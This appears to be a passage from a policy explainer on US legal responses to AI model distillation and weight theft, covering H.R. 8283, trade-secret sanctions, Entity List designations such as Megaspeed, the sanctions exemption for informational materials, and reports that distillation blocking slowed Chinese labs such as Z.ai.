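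The committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April. The budget office expected it to affect "very few additional people and entities". It does not appear to have passed the House by early December, and on 15 November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for Congress to pass it. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. A newer House bill would only have NIST, the government's standards institute, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

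The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, already provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The government therefore doesn't need H.R. 8283 to punish a foreign company that steals weights. At least while the weights are still secret, the Act also covers leaked files better than H.R. 8283, which is about querying models.

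Commerce can also add companies to the Entity List under its existing powers. It listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in November 2026 because they might divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and that Commerce will presume it should refuse. Commerce didn't say in the rule that any diversion had occurred, so listing a company takes much less proof than prosecuting it.

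The obstacle is usually political. As of June, the US had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with China, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026). A developer whose weights end up with a Chinese company can ask for that company to be listed, but trade talks may affect the decision more than the developer's evidence does.

A listing also restricts only what the company can receive from the United States. It doesn't delete the weights the company already has or forbid Americans to download a model it has published. Blocking sanctions go further by banning most dealings with the company, but the emergency powers law behind many of them exempts "information or informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped President Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A host that served a sanctioned company's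 model could argue that the exemption covers weights too, and no court appears to have decided the question.

Limits on access have had more visible effects. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Blocking accounts would not slow a company that already had the weights, but a chip shortage could limit how widely it used them.
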